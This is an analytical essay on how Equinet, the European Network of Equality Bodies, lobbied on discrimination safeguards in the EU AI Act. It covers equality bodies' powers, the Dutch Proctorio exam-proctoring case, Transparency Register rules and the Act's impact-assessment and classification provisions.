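# Equinet's lobbying on algorithmic discrimination in the EU AI Act

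## Equality bodies, Equinet and discrimination by algorithm

Equinet, the European Network of Equality Bodies, is a Brussels-based association of public institutions that help victims of discrimination and promote equal treatment. While the European Union negotiated its AI Act, between 2021 and 2024, Equinet pressed lawmakers to add safeguards against discrimination, require organisations to assess how AI systems affect people's rights, and give equality bodies a part in enforcement. The Act lets an equality body that its government has listed for the purpose see the documentation of high-risk AI systems (those that are allowed but subject to special duties) and request technical tests of them. However, the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis explains in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (2025), a report for the Council of Europe, that only some organisations that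 use these systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and that the authorities that enforce the Act need not investigate the complaints they receive.

### What an equality body can do

*The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination* (Capellà Ricart, 2024) traces equality bodies in EU law to Article 13 of Directive 2000/43/EC, the directive against racial discrimination. The article obliged every member state to designate at least one body to promote equal treatment irrespective of racial or ethnic origin. Later directives added discrimination between women and men to their remit. According to an Equinet brochure (2024), most countries now have a single equality body, while some divide the work between two or three. Croatia, for example, has a general ombudswoman, one for gender equality and one for people with disabilities.

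Equality bodies' powers differ considerably between countries. They give free advice and legal help, and many also take cases to court or decide complaints themselves in an administrative procedure. Some of those decisions are binding. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issues non-binding opinions and can neither impose fines nor award damages, according to *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* in Cursor, the Eindhoven university paper. But in 2025 the Dutch interior minister, Rijkaart, told parliament in *Reactie op evaluaties College voor de Rechten van de Mens* that more than three quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination lead to measures.

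Some equality bodies can also act without an identified victim. Belgium's sued a company whose director had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a statement amounted to direct discrimination, although no rejected applicant had come forward. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman can require public administrations to provide information. Powers like these matter for automated systems because people may not know that a system has disadvantaged them. Capellà Ricart adds that an equality body can pool what many separate complainants know. She warns that the bodies need independence, money and technical staff, which not all of them have.

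Two 2024 directives set minimum standards for equality bodies, including their independence and resources. Member states had until June 2026 to comply. According to the directives' recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties, equality bodies should have the means to check whether automated systems comply with non-discrimination rules. In June 2026 the European Commission issued *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1196* (2026), which sets common indicators of how the bodies function.

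### Who belongs to Equinet and who pays for it

Equinet had 47 members from 38 countries in 2024, according to its *Highlights 2024*. All 27 EU states have a member. The other eleven countries, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, had no vote on the AI Act. A board of nine, all from member institutions, oversees a small secretariat. Fourteen staff and five trainees worked there in 2024, several of the staff for only part of the year. Milla Vidina, a senior policy officer, coordinates the work on AI. Specialists from the member bodies have met to discuss it since 2022, first as an informal cluster and from 2024 as a permanent working group. An official of the French Defender of Rights moderates the group.

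The European Commission is Equinet's main funder, through its programme for citizens, equality, rights and values, and it raised the budget from 2025, partly for work on AI. Individual members have paid for projects of their own choosing, and the Luminate Foundation helped to fund a conference on the AI Act in December 2024. The Commission also wrote the proposal that Equinet wanted to change. Despite this dependence, Equinet told the Commission in its 2021 comments that the proposal gave "insufficient guarantees" that anyone could identify, prevent or remedy discrimination by AI. It is harder to tell from published papers whether the money softened its tone or its choice of demands.

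### What the law forbids, and where algorithms strain it

In EU law, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone else in a comparable situation because of a protected ground such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule or practice that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule or practice is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination is lawful only under specific exceptions in legislation, so how a court classifies a case can decide the outcome.

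The EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Coverage varies by area of life. Xenidis points out that the directives do not cover age, disability, religion or sexual orientation in the purchase of goods and services.

A Finnish credit case shows how the definitions work when a system uses protected characteristics openly. A lender refused a customer online credit based on a score computed from gender, language, age and place of residence, and Finland's non-discrimination tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. Few systems use such characteristics so openly. Machine learning finds correlations, so a model that never receives anyone's ethnic origin can still pick up a proxy for it, such as the neighbourhood where a person lives. If a court regards residence as inherently linked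 to ethnic origin, it can find direct discrimination. Otherwise the claim is one of indirect discrimination, and the organisation may argue that its system is a proportionate way to achieve an aim such as catching fraud. The Dutch agency that pays student grants used a risk profile of this sort to choose whom to visit at home. It later acknowledged that students with a non-European migration background had received higher risk scores and more visits, which Xenidis treats as indirect discrimination.

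A model can also sort people into groups that match no protected ground. Belgium stopped using a fraud-detection system called OASIS in 2023 after researchers exposed a risk of discrimination against people in poverty. Poverty is not a protected ground in the EU directives, so a claimant relying on them would have to show that the system particularly disadvantaged, for example, women or an ethnic minority. A score that adds up several characteristics may also disadvantage a woman with a migration background because of the combination, and the directives only partly recognise such intersectional discrimination. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights forbid discrimination on "any ground such as" those they name, which gives judges more room to recognise other grounds. But the Convention's main non-discrimination article applies only together with another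 Convention right, and the Charter binds states only when they implement EU law.

Under EU law, a claimant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The burden then shifts to the defendant to prove that there was no breach. Legislators designed this rule for people who lack access to the other side's files, so it ought to suit cases about algorithms well.

In practice, a claimant must first suspect that something is wrong, and a person who does not know that an authority used an automated system has no reason to complain about it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents whom the authorities wrongly treated as fraudsters struggled to learn why. The claimant also needs someone to compare herself with. A rejected job applicant may hear who got the job, but people rarely see one another's risk scores. Xenidis calls this isolation "epistemic fragmentation",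 a term she borrows from Milano and Prunkl. She adds that, according to national experts, some courts require a lot of evidence before they shift the burden of proof.

Data protection law fills part of the gap. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an automated credit assessment had prevented a woman from getting a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed that result. This could give a discrimination claimant the comparison she lacks. But the right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court had earlier extended that category to include a credit score on which a lender draws strongly, but many systems merely assist an official, and it is uncertain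 how many of those the right covers.

### The Dutch exam-proctoring case

One complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights went through all of these stages. Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam in the academic year 2020/21, when the pandemic had moved most exams online. To deter cheating, the university used Proctorio, a program that applied face detection to webcam images to check that someone was sitting there. Pocornie, who has dark skin, got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". Several times the program shut her out in the middle of an exam and she had to log in again.

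She suspected that her skin colour was the reason. The university denied this and said that other students had also had trouble logging in, as Erasmus Magazine reported in *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). She then took the case to the Institute with help from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch organisation.

The Institute gave an interim decision in December 2022, which it announced in *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, so the Institute applied case law of the EU's Court of Justice that allows a claimant in that position to rely on more general evidence. Research showed that face detection tends to perform worse on people with darker skin, and both sides agreed that the program had sometimes hindered her. Together these facts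 were enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, the first in a complaint to the Institute about an algorithm.

The Institute could not check most of the university's defence. The supplier denied any discrimination and cited a confidential study by an outside party. Three months earlier, in reply to *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan (D66)* (2022), the education minister had told parliament that the university was relying on that study. The university's own log data were incomplete and contained too little comparison between Pocornie and other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

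Pocornie lost on the main point in the final decision, number 2023-111, of 17 October 2023. The university had responded to the presumption of discrimination with statistics, as Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, described in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023). It maintained that the problems affected students generally. The Institute accepted that her trouble could have had other causes, such as her glasses. It also did not blame the university for failing to test the software for discrimination beforehand, because the university had relied on what Proctorio told it under the pressure of the pandemic.

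She won on a second point. The university had left her complaint unaddressed for seven months, and Erasmus Magazine reported that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. VU Amsterdam's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), refers more mildly to insufficient care. The university apologised to her.

This case gives some, but limited, support to Equinet's argument that equality bodies matter. The shift in the burden of proof worked, because without it Pocornie could hardly have made the university produce and analyse its logs. But the university held the evidence that settled the case throughout, and the final answer came more than two years after the exams and concerned only one student. According to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023), the Institute said that such software may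 discriminate in other situations.

A case is easier when the organisation that holds the data is itself worried about discrimination. Also in 2023, the Institute decided that the Dutch dating app Breeze was right to suspect its own matching algorithm of disadvantaging dark-skinned users. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) analyses the decision in detail. The Institute has since asked Eindhoven University of Technology whether the statistical fairness tests used in computer science can establish discrimination in the legal sense. The Institute reports in its summary of the study, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), that these tests share features with the legal tests for discrimination.

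### The AI Act and Equinet's interventions

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators from the three institutions then met in trilogues, the closed talks that settle the final text of most EU laws, and reached a political deal in December 2023. Parliament and Council adopted the Act in 2024.

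Equinet had started before there was a proposal. Its main contributions, which it lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*, were:

- 2020: the report *Regulating for an Equal AI*, by the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters, on how equality bodies could use existing law against discriminatory AI and what role a new law might give them.
- 2020: a response to the Commission's White Paper on AI, the policy document that prepared the ground for the proposal.
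- 2021: feedback on the proposal itself, critical above all of the parts on monitoring, compliance and enforcement.
- July 2022: the position paper *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality*, intended to inform amendments in the Council and Parliament.
- July 2023: recommendations for the trilogues, in which Equinet welcomed Parliament's stronger protection of fundamental rights and the Council's complaints mechanism but asked for more.
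- Late 2023: a joint statement with ENNHRI, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, before the last trilogue round in December, on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), biometrics and enforcement.

Equinet released the position paper fifteen months after the Commission published its proposal. The Council and Parliament were still working out their positions, so the paper could in principle have reached both. But it carries a 2021 copyright line and in places calls the proposal "forthcoming", so its substance is older than its release. It is therefore a poor guide to what Equinet thought of the amendments in circulation by the summer of 2022.

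## Whether Equinet's work counts as lobbying, and what the register and meeting logs show

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission keep a joint Transparency Register of organisations that seek to influence EU law and policy. They set its rules in the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, which took effect in July 2021, after Equinet's first work on AI but before its position paper and trilogue recommendations. Most of what Equinet did on the AI Act fits the Agreement's definition of lobbying, which it terms "interest representation", but it is harder to determine whether Equinet falls under an exemption for networks of public authorities.

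### What counts as lobbying

Article 3 of the Agreement covers any activity intended to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. Its examples include meetings, conferences, contributions to consultations, position papers and amendments. The definition does not require a commercial interest, so a charity that drafts an amendment is lobbying just as a company would be.

Equinet did nearly everything on that list, from consultation responses to its position paper. In its 2023 recommendations for the trilogues, *Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All*, Equinet told the negotiators which of Parliament's amendments to adopt and proposed its own wording in an appendix. In a joint statement later that year, Equinet and ENNHRI opposed a compromise that would have left it largely to providers to judge whether their systems were high-risk.

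Organisations have to register only for the activities that each institution reserves for registered organisations, even though the Agreement's full title refers to a "mandatory" register. Equinet's papers can therefore count as lobbying even if Equinet did not need to register to publish them.

### Is Equinet exempt?

The Agreement does not apply to the public authorities of member states. Article 4(2)(b) extends this exemption to networks of public authorities, but only if they act "exclusively on behalf of" those authorities. Under Recital 11, such networks may still register if they lobby.

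One argument for exempting Equinet is that its members are public institutions and control it. At the general meeting of 5 October 2022, members adopted the strategic plan for 2023–26 and the work plan for 2023 with all 37 votes in favour, according to the draft minutes (Equinet, 2023). The secretariat prepared the position paper, *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality*, from contributions by specialists in the member bodies, and wrote that the paper's recommendations "aim to reflect the position of equality bodies".

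A disclaimer in the position paper is weak evidence that Equinet was not merely passing on its members' views. According to the disclaimer, the views in the paper "belong to the author", a member of Equinet's staff, and do not necessarily reflect those of individual members. But publishers of EU-funded papers routinely include such wording, and a network can act for its members collectively even when some of them disagree.

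Equinet's members outside the EU are a more serious obstacle to exemption. The position paper lists 47 bodies, eleven of them from non-EU countries. Eight of the eleven sent someone to the 2022 general meeting, and an Albanian commissioner sat on the board. Article 4(2)(d) exempts the authorities of non-EU countries unless a network without diplomatic status represents them. Equinet is a non-profit association under Belgian law and has no diplomatic status.

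Equinet could reply that Article 4(2)(b) doesn't say which countries the public authorities in a network must come from. But recital 11 describes the exempt networks as those of member states' authorities. And if non-EU authorities could gain the exemption by joining a network with EU ones, they could easily get around Article 4(2)(d). Equinet might also argue that it acted only for its EU members on the AI Act. The position paper gives little support for that, because it introduces Equinet as a network of all 47 bodies and doesn't distinguish between them.

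On the stronger reading, Equinet is not exempt, and its work on the AI Act was lobbying under the Agreement. This is an interpretation, since the register's secretariat decides who is eligible to register and no official ruling on Equinet is known.

The Agreement also excludes submissions "based on a grant agreement financed by Union funds". Equinet depends on such grants, and in its review of 2021 Equinet (2022) thanked the Commission for its "invaluable support" through an EU funding programme. The exemption more plausibly covers papers that a grant agreement calls for than everything a grant recipient submits. If general funding were enough, every EU-funded campaign group could claim the exemption, and there would be little point in requiring registered organisations to declare EU grants towards their running costs. Only the text of Equinet's grant agreements could show whether they called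 for any of its papers on AI.

The register also excludes answers to "direct and specific requests" from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise. The Commission consulted Equinet and two EU agencies on the indicators in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1196. This exclusion may cover Equinet's answer, but it doesn't cover Equinet's recommendations to the trilogue negotiators, which were unsolicited.

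### Equinet and ENNHRI in the register

Web searches turn up no register entry for Equinet, but this does not establish that it is unregistered, let alone that it broke a rule. Only a search of the register itself, including past entries, could confirm whether Equinet has registered.

A register entry would show Equinet's estimate of the staff time it devotes to lobbying, the EU laws it targets, its total budget and its main funders. It would probably not show how much Equinet spent on lobbying. Organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to give that figure since September 2021, according to LobbyFacts, a website that republishes the register's data.

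ENNHRI, the network of human rights institutions, is a useful comparison because its members are also state-funded bodies independent of government, from inside and outside the EU, and it shares Equinet's street address in Brussels. ENNHRI first registered on 19 May 2015 and is listed as a non-governmental organisation. It declared eight full-time lobbyists across all subjects in its entry as of April 2024, which LobbyFacts reproduces in *European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI)*. Its 2022 budget was about €1.25 million, roughly two thirds of it from a single Commission programme. ENNHRI named artificial intelligence among the EU files it targeted.

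ENNHRI's registration shows that a network of bodies very similar to Equinet's members can register, but not that a network like Equinet must, since recital 11 lets exempt networks register voluntarily.

The profile also lists six meetings with commissioners or their cabinets (their private offices) between February 2020 and November 2022. The stated subjects were the rule of law, human rights and fundamental rights, with no mention of AI. One meeting, on "fundamental rights", took place on 7 June 2021, less than two months after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. The Act may have come up, but the stated subject is too broad to tell.

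### Meetings that Equinet documented

Equinet published an account of one round of meetings with EU decision-makers during the AI Act negotiations. Its new chair, Laurence Bond of the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, came to Brussels and met Helena Dalli, the Commissioner for Equality. Equinet's co-directors, Anne Gaspard and Tamás Kádár, went with him. The three also met Irena Moozova, the Commission's director for equality and Union citizenship, and the Czech and Swedish permanent representations to the EU. Equinet gives no date, but it describes the two countries as the next to hold the Council presidency, which suggests the meetings took place in the first half of 2022.

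These were useful contacts for anyone interested in the AI Act, because the Czech government held the Council presidency when the Council agreed its position on the Act in December 2022, and Sweden took over the following month. But according to Equinet, the visit focused on the planned law on standards for equality bodies, and its account does not mention AI. The visit is therefore evidence that Equinet had access to these people, but not that it lobbied them on the AI Act.

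The general meeting of October 2022, three months after Equinet released its position paper on AI, followed the same pattern. Dalli was to give a video address, and the speakers on the programme included Silvan Agius from her cabinet and Erik Adell Hellström from the Swedish presidency. The session dealt mainly with the standards law, and members worried that others might lobby against it. AI does not appear in the minutes, but they summarise the discussion in only a few lines.

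Equinet (2024) listed Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, as keynote speaker at its conference on the Act, where he was to discuss how to implement it. *Conference explores equality, the EU AI Act and Equality Bodies*, published by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, gives the date as 12 December 2024, which was too late for the conference to affect the Act's text.

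Equinet's summary of its work on the Act lists papers and consultation responses from the period of the negotiations, but no meetings with Commission officials or members of Parliament (MEPs). Web searches also show no declared meeting between Equinet and Parliament's negotiators. This is weak evidence that there were none, since Equinet had no obligation to list its meetings. A proper check would require searching the Commission's logs and Parliament's list of meetings for 2021 to 2024.

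### What the logs left out

Even a complete search of those logs would miss many contacts, because only the top level of the Commission had to publish meetings. Agence Europe's *Decisions on increasing meetings transparency* (2014) reports that from December 2014, commissioners, members of their private offices and directors-general had to publish, within two weeks, the date, place and topic of each bilateral meeting and the name of the organisation. Directors and heads of unit did not have to, although officials at these levels do much of the detailed work on a law. When Bond visited Brussels, the rule applied to Dalli's position but not to Moozova's.

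Dalli's office may not have had to publish its meeting with Equinet either. The lobbyists' association AALEP explains in *Information on Meetings Held by Members of the EC* that the rule for commissioners did not treat national authorities, whether of member states or other countries, as organisations, but did cover networks representing regional and other sub-national authorities. Equinet is a network of mostly national bodies, and AALEP's summary does not make clear whether the rule covered it.

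The Commission tightened its rules after the AI Act became law. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extended the duty to all staff with management functions, adding about 1,100 officials according to *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025). They must also publish minutes with the main points and the positions expressed, according to the website of the executive agency EACEA. Since January 2025, lobbyists have had to register before they can meet a commissioner or any Commission manager down to head of unit, according to the register's notice *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024). Equinet's status is unsettled, but if it is not exempt, it must register before it can meet the officials who now apply the AI Act.

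Parliament's rules had a different gap. For most of the negotiations, only rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs had to publish their meetings, as Porche (2025) explains in *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*. Rapporteurs lead Parliament's work on a law, and shadow rapporteurs follow it for the other political groups. So Benifei had to declare his meetings on the Act, but an ordinary committee member could meet Equinet and table an amendment it had suggested without declaring the meeting. A member whose assistant had spoken to Equinet instead did not have to declare that either.

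The logs nevertheless record many meetings on the AI Act. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory documented at least 565 meetings between MEPs and business interests on the Act, in findings that PYMNTS reproduced. It calculated that 66% of MEPs' meetings on the Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, so about a third were with others. If a full search found no meeting with Equinet, that would suggest Equinet had little formal contact with the lead negotiators.

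All MEPs and their assistants now have to declare scheduled meetings with lobbyists, but not unscheduled ones. Porche found that 88 MEPs had declared no meetings in almost a year. About half of the entries did not use the organisations' official names from the register, and Porche's own organisation, Transparency International, appeared under three different names. Anyone looking for Equinet would have to try its short name, its full name and perhaps the names of its members.

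If Benifei spoke at Equinet's conference on 12 December 2024 as planned, his log omits the event, even though Equinet had publicly announced it. MP of the Week's *Brando Benifei*, a copy of his declarations to Parliament, has entries for 11 and 16 December but none for the conference. He did declare a speech to a congress of the citizens' movement EUMANS in March 2025.

The least information is available on the Council. The Agreement lets each member state decide whether lobbyists must register before approaching its permanent representation, and Corporate Europe Observatory found no data on lobby meetings about the AI Act there. Equinet's meetings with the Czech and Swedish representations are known because Equinet chose to write about them.

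Equality bodies can also approach their own governments. They are exempt as public authorities, and the EU logs do not cover these contacts. Equinet encouraged this approach for the standards law. At the 2022 general meeting, the German and Irish bodies described how they were pressing for the law nationally, and the secretariat used members' ideas in guidelines for the rest of the network. If members did the same for the AI Act, they may have reached the Council without any record in Brussels.

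## Non-discrimination as a legal aim: risk classes, bans and impact assessments

In its position paper, Equinet asked lawmakers to name equality as a leading fundamental rights concern in the AI Act. Under Article 1 of the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), its purpose includes ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU Charter. The Charter prohibits discrimination, but Article 1 does not mention equality, although it names democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection.

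The Act's legal basis may help explain this. According to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Act rests on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection. The EU treaties have a separate article for laws against discrimination, but it requires every government in the Council to agree. Internal market laws often set common conditions for selling products, and the Commission borrowed many of the Act's mechanisms from product-safety law. Equinet thought this model was poorly suited to dealing with discrimination.

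### The product-safety argument

In outline, Equinet argued as follows:

1. Discrimination harms groups and society as well as individuals, and the harm is often immaterial.
2. Product-safety law looks for defects that make a product dangerous to consumers.
3. The Act sorts AI systems into risk classes on the basis of product-safety law.
4. The risk classes therefore miss much of the harm that discriminatory AI does.

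The claim about harm is sound, because the Belgian employer who announced that he would not hire immigrants discriminated even though no rejected applicant came forward. But algorithmic discrimination often causes material loss too, such as a refused loan, so a law that recognised only material harm would still cover some of it.

Equinet also had a point about product-safety law. That law focuses on products before sale, whereas discrimination often depends on how an organisation uses a system. In their joint statement of late 2023, Equinet and ENNHRI quoted the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that a provider's risk assessment may not match the risks when someone deploys the system. They compared this with products that had injured people even though developers had identified the danger. The comparison partly weakens their argument, because it shows that physical safety also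 depends on use, and product law already has tools for this, such as monitoring after sale and recalls.

Equinet was wrong to write that high-risk classification was "based exclusively on existing product safety legislation". This was true of only one of the two routes to that classification in the Commission's proposal. The other was Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that included hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Equinet also found the proposal's definition of harm in Article 7 unclear. But that article required the Commission to consider effects on fundamental rights when it added uses to the list, including how many people a system could affect and whether they were in a vulnerable position.

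The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page in its online edition of the Act, shows that both routes remained in the final text. By late 2023 Equinet itself was defending the list and, with ENNHRI, urged negotiators to keep the Commission's "objective" classification of every system used for a listed purpose.

Equinet's argument is stronger when applied to what happens after classification. Many products that contain high-risk AI need an assessment by an outside body before sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need one, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" that amended the Act. The provider of a hiring system checks its own compliance. Equinet had wanted stricter safeguards for equality and fundamental rights than for product safety, but on outside assessment the Act is stricter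 about product safety.

### Four different duties

The debate involved four instruments with similar names or purposes:

- Equality impact assessment: a proposal in Equinet's position paper for AI systems whose uses show evident risks of discrimination. Assessment would take place both before and after deployment, throughout a system's life, and would involve third parties as well as developers and users.
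- Equality duty: a standing legal obligation to promote equality and prevent discrimination, which Equinet wanted for all AI developers and users. They would have to monitor the effects of their systems and recruit a diverse workforce, and authorities could punish breaches.
- Data protection impact assessment (DPIA): an existing duty under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It falls on the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms.
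- Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA): the assessment that certain deployers must carry out under Article 27 of the AI Act.

Equinet based its case for equality duties on Articles 8 and 10 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which oblige the EU to pursue equality and combat discrimination in all its policies. The articles gave lawmakers a reason to consider such duties but do not bind companies. The Act contains no general equality duty, and it mentions diverse development teams only as a possible subject for voluntary codes of conduct.

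The omnibus added a narrower tool, Article 4a, which allows deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Strict conditions apply, and the article does not require these organisations to look for bias. An equality duty would have required them to monitor the effects.

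Equinet misread the GDPR when it argued that an AI Act without mandatory assessments would be inconsistent with data protection law. It claimed that Article 35(3)(a) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for "all machine learning systems". The provision covers a "systematic and extensive evaluation of personal aspects" of people through automated processing, where decisions with legal or similarly significant effects rest on that evaluation. A model that predicts when a pump will fail does not meet this test. Other parts of Article 35 can also require a DPIA, but none does so just because a system uses machine learning.

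The error has limited consequences, because systems that score job applicants, borrowers or benefit claimants will usually need a DPIA. But one could then object that a further assessment would be redundant. In a legal opinion, the consultancy AWO (2023) answered that, in practice, DPIAs are likely to emphasise data security and confidentiality over broader risks to fundamental rights.

### Assessing first and classifying afterwards

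Equinet wanted impact assessments to determine a system's risk level. The law could vary the level of oversight or the size of sanctions only after an assessment of equality and human rights. Affected people would help design and carry out the assessments. This would allow a system to be regulated strictly because of its effects on people, even if the drafters of Annex III had not foreseen that use.

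Equinet recommends limiting equality impact assessments to AI systems with evident discrimination risks, but it also recommends making assessment a condition for distinguishing between risks. The practical objection to the second recommendation is that somebody would have to assess every system, including spam filters and warehouse software, to find out which ones deserved attention. Equinet's paper does not reconcile the two recommendations. A short screening test for every system might do so, but Equinet did not propose one.

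Case-by-case classification would also make the law less predictable, since two assessors could reach different results for the same use. Equinet and ENNHRI themselves appealed to legal certainty in 2023, when they opposed letting providers judge whether a listed system was really high-risk. Equinet could reply that its own scheme involved outsiders, whereas the compromise left the decision to the provider. Involving outsiders addresses the concern about self-interest, but it doesn't make the results more predictable.

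### How the FRIA changed during the negotiations

The Commission's proposal contained no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Parliament added one in June 2023 as Article 29a, for deployers of nearly all the high-risk uses in Annex III, public or private. They would have had to check that the use complied with fundamental rights law and draw up a plan to reduce the harm, without which they could not have used the system. Except for small and medium-sized deployers, they would also have had to seek the views of affected groups' representatives, expressly including equality bodies, and allow six weeks for a reply.

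Equinet asked the trilogue negotiators to adopt this article. It argued that discrimination law applies to the use of a system, so someone has to examine the effects of that use, and that input from equality bodies would keep the assessments consistent with the law. It is uncertain how much input equality bodies could have given, because many are short of technical staff and thousands of deployers might have written to them. But the draft required deployers to ask for input and did not require equality bodies to reply, so they could have chosen the cases that mattered most.

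By late 2023 the negotiators were considering a duty for the public sector only. Equinet and ENNHRI objected that private organisations were an equally important source of discrimination by AI. They also opposed relying on a planned directive that would make companies examine their effects on human rights and the environment. The directive required less information than Parliament's FRIA, so they thought public and private deployers would end up with different standards.

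The final Article 27, as the European Commission's *Article 27* reproduces it, is a compromise. The duty applies only to high-risk systems from the Annex III list, excluding those for critical infrastructure. It covers:

- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services;
- any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

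Before first using the system, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the people and groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, but it must update the information when it considers that something has changed. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, except under certain urgent authorisations.

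Deployers do not have to consult anyone. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, they "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, such as affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but the recital does not name equality bodies. Article 27 also omits Parliament's express ban on using a system without a plan to reduce harm. The Spanish consumer federation CECU warned in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) that the assessment could become a "tick box" exercise.

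The Dutch exam-proctoring case shows what the duty might change. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did not blame VU Amsterdam for failing to test Proctorio's software beforehand. Monitoring students for cheating in exams is now a listed high-risk use, so a university would normally have to carry out a FRIA as a public body or a provider of public services. It would have to consider students with dark skin if they were likely to be affected. But Article 27 does not expressly require a test, and deployers must take the provider's information into account, so a university could still rely heavily on the provider's assurances.

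### A welfare office, a bank and an employer

Suppose a welfare office uses AI to decide who is entitled to a benefit. *Essential Services*, part of the European Commission's draft guidance, treats decisions to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits as potentially high-risk. As a public body, the office must carry out a FRIA. Article 27 refers to affected groups in general, not only those that discrimination law protects, so the office should consider people in poverty, for example, if the system puts them at particular risk.

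A bank that scores loan applicants must also carry out a FRIA, although it is private, because the Act specifically includes credit scoring. Under this rule, the Finnish lender that used gender, language and age in its scores would have had to consider in advance how they affected people of different genders, languages and ages. But the credit-scoring category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a bank that uses AI only to flag suspicious payments would not need a FRIA on this ground.

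A private retailer that screens CVs with AI normally does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because it is neither a public body nor a provider of public services, and recruitment is not one of the uses for which every deployer must carry one out. The screening is still high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidance on employment concludes that the Act's exemptions do not apply to a system that evaluates candidates and affects which of them employers see. On the wording of Article 27, a private hospital that provides public healthcare would have to assess the same software before using it to screen nurses' applications.

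The Act still requires the retailer to arrange human oversight and tell applicants about the system, and the provider must examine its data for bias. Discrimination law applies in full, and the GDPR will often require a DPIA. But the retailer has no specific duty to consider, before it starts using the system, which groups are at risk in its own recruitment.

### The case for a narrower duty

The Council's position of December 2022 did not include a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It also narrowed the high-risk category to exclude systems unlikely to cause serious fundamental rights violations or other significant risks. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) likewise describe the category as "limited and proportionate".

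Parliament and Council gave the fullest official statement of the burden argument later, in the recitals of the 2026 omnibus. They explained that technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also stressed that most EU companies are small or medium-sized. These passages concern the Act's obligations in general and do not explain why Article 27 leaves out most private employers.

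Opponents of a fundamental rights impact assessment could also point out that other parts of the law require providers to manage risks before they sell a system and allow market surveillance authorities to act after something has gone wrong. AWO replied that providers cannot fully foresee how a deployer will use a system, and that acting afterwards does not replace planning. This is a good reason to require some assessment from deployers, but not necessarily the same assessment from a small shop as from a ministry.

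The burden argument supports exempting small organisations or giving them a simpler form. It doesn't justify where Article 27 draws the line, since a small lender must assess its credit scoring while a multinational retailer need not assess software that filters thousands of job applicants. Public bodies' different responsibilities may explain why they have a stricter duty, but not why the Act treats borrowers differently from job applicants, who may depend just as much on the result.

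### The exemption filter and the bans

Equinet and ENNHRI failed to keep an exemption out of Article 6. It lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or preparing for a human assessment. Equinet and ENNHRI had warned that such a rule would encourage providers to play down risks.

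The final filter does not exempt listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, so the exemption should not cover most systems that score individuals. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but it still makes the first judgment itself. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), warned that unclear classification could create loopholes. The omnibus kept the registration duty but removed the provider's short summary of its grounds from the required entry, which makes doubtful claims harder for outsiders to spot.

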